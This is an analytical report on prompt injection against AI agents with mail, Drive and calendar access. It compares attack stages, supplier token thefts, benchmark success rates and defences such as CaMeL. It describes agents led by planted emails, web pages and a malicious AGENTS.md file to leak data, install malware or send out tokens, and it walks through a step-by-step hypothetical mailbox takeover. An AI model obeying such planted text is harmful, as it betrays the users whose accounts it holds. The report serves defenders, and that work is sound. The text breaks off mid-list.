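| Privilege escalation | Approvals switched off | None needed | None described |
| Reconnaissance | Map of the organization | None | List of files on the computer |
| Persistence | Scheduled agent | Approved application or webhook | New chat account and scheduled task |
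| Command and control | Emails to the victim | None | Chat, then the attacker's server |
| Lateral movement | Phishing messages to colleagues | None | Not demonstrated |
| Actions on objective | Documents and a password stolen | Not demonstrated | Files copied and deleted |

AgentForger appears to cover all seven stages, more than any attack in the paper. That count includes reconnaissance that the attacker requested by email and phishing messages that didn't compromise any colleagues in the test. A stricter count would be closer to the five that earlier attacks reached.

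The attack in *The Agent Clicks Approve* isn't the mildest just because its column has the most gaps, since an attacker with a token can search a mailbox directly without sending a model further orders. Brodt and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that install conventional malware, where the language model is only the way in. The same applies to OpenClaw once the remote-control program is running. Making the model more resistant to injected text at that stage would not remove the attacker.

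## What does an attacker gain compared with a stolen password or token?

Attackers often break into mailboxes to reach something else, such as the user's other accounts. Shops, banks and employers use email to confirm people's identity, so an attacker who can read an inbox may be able to get into accounts the user never connected to an agent. How much the attacker can reach depends partly on the permissions, and partly on whether the attacker has the password, has a token, or can only influence what the agent does.

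### What each permission is worth

Permission to read mail is probably the most valuable of the common permissions, although it sounds harmless. Websites email password-reset links and one-time codes, and some replace passwords with magic links, which sign in whoever opens them. An attacker who can read new messages can request one of these and use it. Composio, a company that connects AI agents to other services, reports that an attacker with stolen tokens for some employees' Gmail accounts used magic links to get into auxiliary company systems (Composio, 2026).

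Old mail is useful too, because people email each other passwords. Even read-only access to one inbox can therefore put other companies at risk. After a breach in 2025, the software company Elastic found that an attacker might have had this kind of access to one of its inboxes. Elastic scanned the inbox, found a few incoming emails with credentials that might still have worked, and warned the customers concerned.

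Permission to send mail lets the attacker exploit the trust that recipients place in the user. A message from the user's real account passes the checks that catch forged senders, and the recipient may already be corresponding with the user. The obvious use is payment fraud, in which the attacker sends different bank details to a customer who is about to pay an invoice. This works much better if the attacker can also read mail, because they can find out which invoice is due and copy the user's style. With `gmail.send` alone, they can't read any mail, including replies.

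Files are less useful than email for password resets but may contain secrets in bulk, such as payroll records, passport scans or a spreadsheet of shared passwords. API keys are an attractive target because a key usually works immediately, without a second login step. Zenity Labs' attack on ChatGPT and Google Drive targeted them.

An attacker who can edit files can change the bank details in a list of suppliers and wait for the accounts department to use it. Nobody receives a suspicious message, because colleagues open a document they already trust. Sharing a file with an outside address can have a longer effect, because the share stays in the file's settings after the user revokes the agent's access. Deleting files is useful mainly for sabotage or extortion, and the user can often restore them from a trash folder.

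A calendar shows who is meeting whom, and when the user will be on a plane and unable to answer the phone. Entries may also contain meeting links and passcodes. With permission to create events, the attacker can invite colleagues to a meeting in the user's name. A calendar alone is less useful to an attacker than a mailbox, but it helps them time a fraud.

Permission to write scripts gives the attacker speed and persistence more than access to new data, because a script still needs authorization for whatever it reads. The script in the Google Sheets attack copied 12 workbooks without further help from the model. A script on a timer could also keep checking for new mail if the user had authorized it to read mail.

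### A hypothetical account

Suppose Maya manages the office of a small architecture firm. Both are invented. She has connected an agent to her work calendar and to Gmail, where it holds `gmail.modify` and can therefore read, send and rearrange mail. She has never connected the firm's accounting service to anything. An attacker with a copy of the agent's token could do the following:

1. Search the mailbox for receipts and welcome messages, which reveal the accounting service the firm uses.
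2. Check the calendar and find that Maya will be on a flight on Thursday afternoon.
3. Enter her email address on the accounting service's "forgot password" page during the flight.
4. Open the link in the reset email and choose a new password.
5. Move the reset email to the trash so that she doesn't see it when she lands.
6. Change the bank details on the firm's invoices, then email a customer from Maya's account to say that the new details are correct.

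The accounting service accepts control of Maya's mailbox as proof of her identity, so permission to read her mail was enough to get in, even though the agent's consent screen never listed the service.

With read-only access to mail, the attacker could still complete the first four steps, but the reset email would stay in her inbox. The attack would fail at the fourth step if the accounting service also required a code from an app on her phone. A code sent by email wouldn't help, because the attacker could read it too.

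This plan is much harder for an attacker who can only steer the agent. Reset links usually expire, so the agent has to read the inbox and pass on the link in time, but an ordinary assistant reads the inbox only when Maya asks about her mail. A forged agent that runs every few minutes, like the one in AgentForger, would remove most of this difficulty. Without one, the attacker would do better to look for passwords in old messages, where timing doesn't matter.

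### Password, token or influence over the agent

The table compares the three attackers, assuming that the token and the agent have the same scopes.

| | Has the password | Has the token | Can only steer the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The password, perhaps from a fake login page | A copy of the token, perhaps from a supplier's servers | A way to put text where the agent will read it |
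| Reach | Nearly the whole account, including its security settings | Anything the scopes allow | Only what the agent's tools can do within those scopes |
| Reliability | High after signing in | High | Depends on the model, the wording and the user's request |
| Duration | Until the password changes and open sessions end | Until the token expires or someone revokes it; a refresh token can obtain new access tokens | Usually one task, unless the attacker leaves something behind |
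| Multi-factor login | Often stops the attacker | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |
| Password change | Stops new sign-ins | Often no effect, though some services cancel certain tokens | Doesn't remove the injected text; may disconnect the agent on some services |
| Traces in the logs | A sign-in, often from a new device or place | Requests in the application's name, often from an unfamiliar address | Requests from the application's usual address |

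A password gives the widest access. An attacker who has it can change the recovery address, set up forwarding, or approve an application of their own, which most mail and file scopes don't allow an application to do. But companies have also put the most effort into protecting passwords. Multi-factor login protects sign-in by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A token is issued after sign-in, so the service doesn't normally require that proof again.

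In Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a writer from Material Security, which sells Google Workspace protection, claims that stolen tokens survive password resets and don't expire. Limits on token lifetimes make this too strong as a general rule, but a user who only changes their password shouldn't assume that a thief has lost access.

The attacker who steers the agent has the weakest position in most rows. They can't call the mail service directly, and the connector may offer fewer operations than the token would allow. O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, explains how Composio limits this attacker. Its software keeps the token away from the model, as connectors normally do, and checks permissions in ordinary code. If an administrator has forbidden deletion, the agent can't delete anything, whatever instructions the text contains. O'Leary works for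 Composio, but acknowledges that an attacker can still use an injection to misuse any access the session has.

On the other hand, this attacker doesn't have to steal a password or token. Someone who wants a token has to break into a computer that holds one, or trick somebody into approving a malicious application. Steering the agent may take only one email, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand people to make up for a low success rate.

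The agent's requests also come from an application the user trusts, which affects what investigators can find afterwards. The tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft, were valid, but the thieves used them from internet addresses that Drift didn't use. Salesloft's *Trust Center* told partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, so they should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Google's investigators published 20 addresses linked to the theft, and 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

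A hijacked agent would pass Salesloft's test, because the provider's own servers would send the request. As with ShadowLeak, investigators would depend on the provider's records. According to O'Leary, Composio by default keeps the full contents of requests and responses for up to a year, which might include the malicious email and the call that followed it. This can put a second copy of users' private mail on Composio's servers. A customer can turn off this storage and still keep a record of which tool ran, when, and for which user, but an investigator might then see that the agent sent an email without learning why.

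### Salesloft Drift: tokens for hundreds of companies

In 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into the systems of three companies that supplied AI agents or the connections between agents and other services, stole tokens, and used them directly. None of the companies or investigators reports that prompt injection played a part.

Drift talks to visitors on companies' websites. Customers connected it to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many businesses keep client records. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows there, then got into Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't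 explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from customers took place between 8 and 18 August. The attacker first counted the records of each type in a company's Salesforce account, then exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake, a data storage service. The researchers believe the attacker was mainly after credentials. The attacker deleted the export jobs, but this didn't erase the logs.

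Support records were a good place to find credentials because customers paste them into requests for help. Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

The attacker also used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, not for other accounts at the same company. Elastic had connected its exposed inbox to Drift Email.

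Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Both numbers can be right, because some of the organizations Google counted may not have found any stolen data, or may have chosen not to announce it.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known theft. Salesloft later replaced the central keys that Drift used for OAuth, which invalidated all the affected tokens. It couldn't do the same for customers who had connected services with API keys, so it told them to revoke the keys themselves.

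### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and applications for developers. Its breach in 2026 began at Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let agents build documents and take actions in a user's other applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had apparently signed up with a work account and granted what Context.ai calls "Allow All" permissions.

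Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer and closed the environment. Its *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, reported that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens for some of its consumer users, which the company had learned partly from Vercel. Closing the environment came too late to protect those users, because a copied token can still be used after the server it came from is shut down.

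According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Developers often keep keys and database passwords in them. Vercel calls the exposed variables "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, and it advised customers to replace any secrets the variables contained.

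Neither company explains how a token with limited scopes led to control of the whole Workspace account, or how the attacker then got into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker could have used a password reset or magic link for the second step, but that is a guess.

Context.ai points out that Vercel's Workspace settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access, while Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai. Both are probably right, since a stricter policy at Vercel might have stopped the grant, and the thief couldn't have used it without first getting into Context.ai.

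Vercel hasn't said how many customers were affected in total. It first identified a "limited subset" and later found a few more accounts. It also estimates that the compromise of Context.ai's application potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations. According to The Hacker News (2026), someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known hacking group, offered the stolen data for $2 million, though we can't tell from the asking price how much data the seller had. Trend Micro's timeline includes one customer's report that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin.

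### Composio: an internal agent as the way in

Prompt injection is easiest to imagine in Composio's breach on 21 May 2026. Composio believes the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns written by a language model, until one gave them a foothold in an internal agent. Composio used this agent to monitor its systems and report faulty connectors. The attacker went through the agent to reach software that repairs connectors automatically, registered malicious tool definitions, and eventually ran their own code where Composio executes tool calls.

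One of the exploits may have been text that steered the internal agent, but Composio doesn't mention prompt injection, and the attacker could equally have used an ordinary software flaw. Either way, the attacker got copies of users' tokens and didn't need to manipulate those users' own agents.

Composio says the attacker first broke into its internal agent, and it reports the magic links from employees' mail as a separate finding. Help Net Security presents the Composio and Vercel breaches as the same attack, which began with a stolen OAuth token. That description fits Vercel fairly well but differs from Composio's account.

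The leak covered 5,001 GitHub connections and 12 Gmail connections, along with a few for other services, many of which were Composio's own test accounts. One of the GitHub tokens was internal and gave access to Composio's production code. The company took its dashboard offline while it disguised parts of the code, so that the attacker couldn't use what they had learned to find more flaws.

The attacker also probably had access to a store of 5,241 Composio API keys, which developers use to act through their users' connections. Before the breach, developers could apparently turn off a setting that hid users' access tokens and then use a key to retrieve them. A single key might therefore have exposed many people's accounts, and the number of leaked connections could understate the risk. Composio has since stopped returning the tokens. Its bulletin doesn't establish what data the attacker took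 from users' accounts.

### One supplier, many grants

Composio puts the leaked connections at about 0.3% of its active total. Its list adds up to 5,042, which gives a rough idea of how many connections the company held:

5,042 ÷ 0.003 ≈ 1.7 million

An attacker who steers agents has to get text to each user and hope that each agent follows it. An attacker who breaks into a supplier can take thousands of tokens at once, and users' caution about suspicious emails doesn't protect them. A supplier is therefore a more attractive target than almost any individual user, and more so with every new connection.

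Many of the people whose tokens Composio held had probably never heard of it, because they were customers of other companies that used it. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* says that Hyperagent used Composio to connect to outside services, and learned late on 21 May that the breach had affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of its customers. Mintlify also notified customers whose tokens had leaked, and ended its existing integrations with Composio.

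The first announcements also tended to understate the damage. Salesloft initially indicated that the theft hadn't affected customers who didn't use Salesforce. Two days after Google published this, Google's investigators advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as potentially compromised. Context.ai took about a month to realize that tokens were missing. Hatz AI recalls in *Composio Tool Deprecation* that Composio's first message indicated that Hatz was unaffected. Later the same day, Composio recommended that all users reset their connected accounts. Hatz disabled the integrations and revoked what it could, which was sensible because a supplier's early all-clear is weak evidence while the investigation continues.

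Cleaning up took more than deleting the connections. Composio revoked tokens across roughly 100 services and contacted more than 50 providers, but it couldn't revoke some connections (under 5%). Google refused some of Composio's requests, such as those for applications that a Workspace administrator had approved. Those tokens remained valid, and an administrator had to remove the application from Google's side.

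As of September 2026, deleting a connection in Composio stopped further calls through Composio but didn't, by default, send the connected service a request to cancel the token. A thief with a copy of the token could therefore keep using it. It is safer to revoke the application's access in the settings of the Google, Microsoft or GitHub account.

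## How often do these attacks succeed, and have they been used on real victims?

In the tests that AI developers published in 2026, a single injected instruction seldom worked on the strongest models. Attackers did better when they could try repeatedly, and much better against weaker models or on tasks that suited them. It is harder to establish whether anyone has robbed a real victim this way. Attackers have put hidden instructions in real emails, but finding such an email doesn't show that an agent obeyed it.

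### The latest models

Developers publish most of these results in system cards, the test reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also found it more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Still, the figures for Opus 5 are probably a fair guide to Opus 5.5.

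The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the main success rates, which come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for testing AI systems by attacking them. A single attempt against Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the previous version, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The most resistant model from any other developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

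Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. A score of zero is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't rule out a low failure rate. If we treat them as a random sample of the situations a browser agent might meet, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is:

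1 − 0.025^(1/129) ≈ 0.028

So attacks could still succeed in nearly 3% of such situations. Anthropic also chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and a real attacker would look for situations Anthropic hadn't thought of.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test of indirect prompt injection, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to redirect an agent through text from third parties. The attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and 3.77% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

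OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the score may partly reflect training against the same kind of attacker. OpenAI's separate jailbreak tests are a better check of whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, because half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data.

Astra did less well on Gray Swan's benchmark. This version had 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026, in which the agent was writing code, operating a computer or using tools. The goals of the attacks included data theft, data destruction and unauthorized payments. With its safeguards on, Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

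### One model, four success rates

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% may not be directly comparable, so they don't establish that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Both figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark, with 15 attempts allowed, but the two companies report different results for the same model, Sol. The table includes two further tests of Sol.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the percentage measures | Result |
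|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test with GPT-Red | Attacks that worked | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic reports it | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, as OpenAI reports it | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's test with a planted message board | Runs in which the model followed the instructions | 52% |

The gap between Sol's scores of 20.0% and 27.0% may come from different sets of attacks, versions of Sol or settings. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may reflect later versions of older models. The seven-point gap is nearly as large as Astra's entire score.

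Both sets of figures include Sol, though, which allows a rough comparison. In Anthropic's figures, Opus 5 failed a tenth as often as Sol, while in OpenAI's, Astra failed a little under a third as often as Sol. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra on this kind of test, but the evidence would be stronger if someone had run both models on the same attacks with the same settings.

The message board test shows how much results depend on the situation. OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task and let it find a board containing instructions such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% result doesn't describe ordinary use. Astra looked at the same board and followed none of the instructions.

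GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, varied even more between tests. Anthropic reports that attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, which used only two injected notes, it followed the note in all 18 undefended runs.

The ranking of models can even change from one test to another. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time in the browser test without safeguards, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an attack success rate of 5.9% within 15 attempts. Companies could therefore reasonably choose different models for browser agents and coding agents.

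#### Whether the attacker can adapt

Gray Swan collected its attacks before Astra's release, so the attackers couldn't adapt them to it. An adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and tries something else. VentureBeat contrasts these two approaches in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards from earlier in the year. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against an adaptive attacker in four settings and ran a one-week contest in which people tried to break the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one section on injection, with connector attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

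A high score against known attacks means the system blocks most of them. This is useful because many attackers copy old attacks, but known attacks are an easier test than new ones.

That connector test was nevertheless the one closest to an agent with access to someone's mail. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on it, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-thinking. OpenAI has since dropped the test because recent models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Users who want to know about connected mailboxes are left with results from coding and computer use.

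#### Safeguards and denominators

Developers often add software that looks for injections or blocks actions, so a product's protection doesn't depend only on the model's own resistance. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded about 31% of the time without these safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the safeguards, so the higher rate could be the relevant one for its customers.

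The percentages also have different denominators. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted the share of all attacks that worked. With improved safeguards, this was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose there were 25 environments, and 35 of the 2,500 attacks succeeded, which is 1.4%. If all 35 successes were in one environment, an attacker with 100 tries would get into 4% of environments. If every environment had at least one success, the attacker would get into all of them.

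### What happens when the attacker tries again

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when attempts cost almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The attacker gets in about 63% of the time.

If attempts were independent, a failure would give no information about whether the next attempt would succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and the table shows how far off that assumption is by comparing the formula with published results for four Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The figures for the other two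 models are Gray Swan results quoted by Schneier.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured success rate is always lower than it would be if each attempt were independent. For Opus 4.6, the rate would then have reached 78.6% after eight attempts, but the attacker needed 200.

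The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, as before. But after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only one of them, so the rate is 1% instead of 63%. Real tests fall between these extremes. Once the attacker has succeeded in the easy scenarios, further attempts are mostly against the hard ones.

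An attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts, as Radware did over several versions of ShadowLeak. But a developer or user who notices the failures may block the attacker, and benchmarks normally don't simulate such blocking.

An attack that works 1% of the time in a test could have more than a 63% chance of succeeding against a real victim, because the attacker can test different versions beforehand and send only the best one. That single attempt's chance of success may be far higher than the benchmark's average.

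An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can also make up for a low success rate by targeting many people. Suppose someone emails 1,000 people whose agents will all read the message, and each agent has a 1% chance of obeying it. On average ten agents will obey, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the number will vary more if the outcomes are strongly correlated. If everybody uses the same model with the same settings, the email might work on nearly all the agents or nearly none.

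### Tests by people other than the developers

Lan and colleagues at eBay found a much higher rate. Their web page got an agent to send out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way if the runs were independent. They measured success by recording what arrived at the attacker's server, which is more reliable than asking the agent or reading its answer.

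But the number is precise only for this setup, which favoured the attacker. The model (Qwen2.5 7B) was small, already had the secrets in its input, and had standing instructions that covered little beyond the format for using tools. The agent also received the text of each page uncleaned, though each field was limited to 500 characters. The attacks, however, were deliberately simple, with no elaborate disguise.

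We therefore can't assume that 89% of attacks on ChatGPT or Claude would work. The result is more relevant to personal assistants built from a small free model and a few tools. These are now easy to build, and may have nothing like the training or safeguards that a large developer provides.

Lan and colleagues also had the agent split a secret across several requests. This reduced how much any single request revealed by 73% and got past simple filters that look for private data in outgoing traffic. ZombieAgent exploited the same weakness.

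Varonis tested an OpenClaw agent on a task closer to ordinary office work. Phishing messages fooled the agent and exposed user data, according to *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026). Phishing differs from hidden text because it can fool an agent the same way it fools a person, with a plausible request to a reader who wants to be helpful.

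TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* describes a similar case, ReLeak, a set of three flaws that Cato AI Labs found in 2026. Copilot rejected a direct instruction in an email but followed one that Cato presented as a routine business requirement. In one version, Cato got the data out through Teams, as Aim had done in EchoLeak a year earlier. In another, Copilot saved a document to OneDrive or SharePoint with a link in it, and a Microsoft service that inspects new files visited the link. Microsoft has fixed all three flaws.

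### Instructions planted for real victims

Attackers have started to try this outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that the email security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. This is an obvious tactic, because the extra text adds no expense to an email the criminal is already sending, and the assistant may be fooled even if the recipient isn't.

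In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. Such tools could let people carry out attacks they couldn't devise themselves, although the tools may not work on current products.

To show that a planted instruction did harm, an investigator would need to know that an agent read it and that it caused the agent to do something the user hadn't asked for. Finding the email in a spam filter doesn't establish either, and the filter may have stopped the email before any agent could read it.

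The closest to a complete case involves a coding agent. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use that name for files of standing instructions to coding agents. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which keep a user signed in to a service.

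Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it caused meaningful damage. Its researchers then reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They couldn't find out how the file got into the folder, and assumed a browser had downloaded it from a compromised website.

This is better evidence than a suspicious email, because the file was on a real customer's machine and the researchers confirmed that agents would act on it. But an important difference from an attack through a mailbox is that coding agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md, whereas an email assistant is supposed to treat a stranger's email as information. The attacker was also trying to steal session tokens and run malware on the computer, not to use a mail or Drive connector that the user had already authorized.

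As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using prompt injection to misuse a victim's connected mailbox or files. In the thefts from Salesloft Drift's customers and the other supplier breaches, the attackers used stolen tokens directly rather than prompt injection.

#### Demonstrations that sound like crimes

Reports of real attacks can be hard to tell from reports of research. TechRadar's headline about ReLeak refers to hackers and a campaign to steal data from victims. The hackers were Cato's researchers, and TechRadar reports in the article that there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in real attacks.

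The same confusion can get into databases. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, says that data thefts occurred before OpenAI's fix. The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated. Radware's report describes thefts that its own researchers staged, but none from a real victim. The monitor cites the claimed thefts to classify ZombieAgent as an incident, in which harm has happened, instead of a hazard, in which it could happen. Anyone who counted the monitor's incidents to estimate how common these attacks are would include this one by mistake.

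Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is better evidence, though it covers only one flaw. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. But it had an obvious reason to want that answer, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

### Why silence doesn't tell us much

If criminals were regularly robbing people through their AI agents, we might expect to have heard about it. How strongly we should expect this depends on how often such thefts would become public.

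Suppose that only 1% of successful thefts lead to a public report that correctly identifies prompt injection, and that each theft is independent of the others. The chance that k thefts produce no report at all is:

0.99ᵏ

If each theft independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that we would have heard of none would be about 37% after 100 thefts and under 1% after 500. The 1% figure is invented, but the calculation suggests that the absence of reported cases is fairly good evidence against a huge wave of attacks and poor evidence against a few dozen careful ones. Thefts in the same campaign aren't independent, because investigators who identify one victim may find the rest. A large campaign is therefore even more likely to be discovered than the formula suggests, while an attack on one chosen person may have no other victims who could lead investigators to it.

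The true rate could easily be that low. As with ShadowLeak, the user may notice nothing, and only the agent's provider may have records of what happened. If stolen information is later used in a fraud, the victim's company will probably suspect a stolen password or a careless employee first, since both are common. By the time anyone asks the provider, the malicious email may be gone.

An agent can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The data exfiltration rate was 4.3% without a policy on when to ask for confirmation and 4.5% with one. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Even so, an investigator who finds private data in the wrong place can't assume that someone planted an instruction.

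Another, less worrying explanation for the lack of cases is that criminals may not need prompt injection yet, because fake login pages and stealing tokens from suppliers still work. Injection would become more attractive as more people connect agents to their accounts and as companies get better at stopping the alternatives. If so, the current lack of cases is little evidence of how well agents would resist attacks.

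### Who reports the flaws

Most of the people who look for these flaws work for companies that sell protection against them. They have the skills and the time, and the public would know much less without them. But these companies benefit when a flaw sounds frightening, and they have little reason to report which products they failed to break.

The claim that a flaw existed is usually the safest, because the vendor can reproduce the attack and has its own reputation to protect. When OpenAI or Microsoft fixes something, it has at least accepted that the flaw was real. Success rates deserve more suspicion, particularly a rate of 100% reported without the number of trials. Claims about how many organizations are at risk are weaker still, since they often count everyone who uses the product.

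Collections of published attacks also make attacks seem to succeed more often than they do, even if every report is accurate. A researcher who tries ten products and breaks one will write about that one. Readers see a long list of successes and can't tell how many attempts failed.

The developers have the opposite incentive, to make their models look safe, and they choose which tests to run, which settings to use and which results to feature. Gray Swan is a partial check because it supplies the attacks, but it works with the developers whose models it tests. Researchers at eBay or a university have less stake in the results, though they tend to have smaller budgets and test fewer models.

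Bad results that a developer publishes about its own models are therefore particularly informative. OpenAI's only commercial reason to publish the 52% result for Sol was that it made Astra look better by comparison. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in its coding tests, which is harder to explain as advertising.

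## Which defences reduce the risk, and what does each leave open?

Defences against prompt injection can act when the attacker's text arrives, when the model reads it, when the agent tries to do something, or after the damage. The earlier defences are meant to keep the text from influencing the model. Because they sometimes fail, the later ones limit what the agent can do.

### Filters and training

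A filter is usually a separate model that checks incoming text for signs of an injection. Training changes the agent's own model. The developer gives it many tasks in which an email or web page contains planted instructions, and rewards it for sticking to the user's request. Neither defence takes features away from the user. Training also helps with harms that no permission check can detect, such as a summary with the wrong bank details.

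One can reasonably argue for relying mainly on these methods as models improve. Attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by more than half between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. People still use email although spam filters make mistakes, and employers give staff access to payments knowing that some will fall for a fraud. If injections work rarely enough, the expected loss may be smaller than the value of an assistant without restrictions.

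This argument depends on the low rates holding up against attackers who adapt, and they often haven't. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They designed new attacks for each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They had more computing power and feedback than most criminals would, but criminals can also practise on a commercial agent.

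The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection in the way that developers prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no such separation. The NCSC advises developers to limit what a hijacked system can do, and to consider whether a language model is the right tool if they can't accept the remaining risk.

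The companies that train the models don't claim to have solved the problem either. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In its 2026 guidance on designing agents, the company recommends limiting the damage when manipulation succeeds. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that an attack success rate of about 1% in its browser tests was still a meaningful risk. Both companies' models have improved since then, but developers still can't predict which malicious emails will succeed.

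An attack success rate of one in 500 seems acceptable for an agent that summarizes newsletters, but much too high for one that pays bills that arrive in a mailbox anyone can email.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which the model that decides what to do never reads the stranger's text. CaMeL doesn't make the model itself harder to fool.

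Suppose the user asks the agent to send the plumber's latest invoice to their accountant, whose address is in a notes file. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the invoice, open the notes, get the accountant's address, send the email.
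2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
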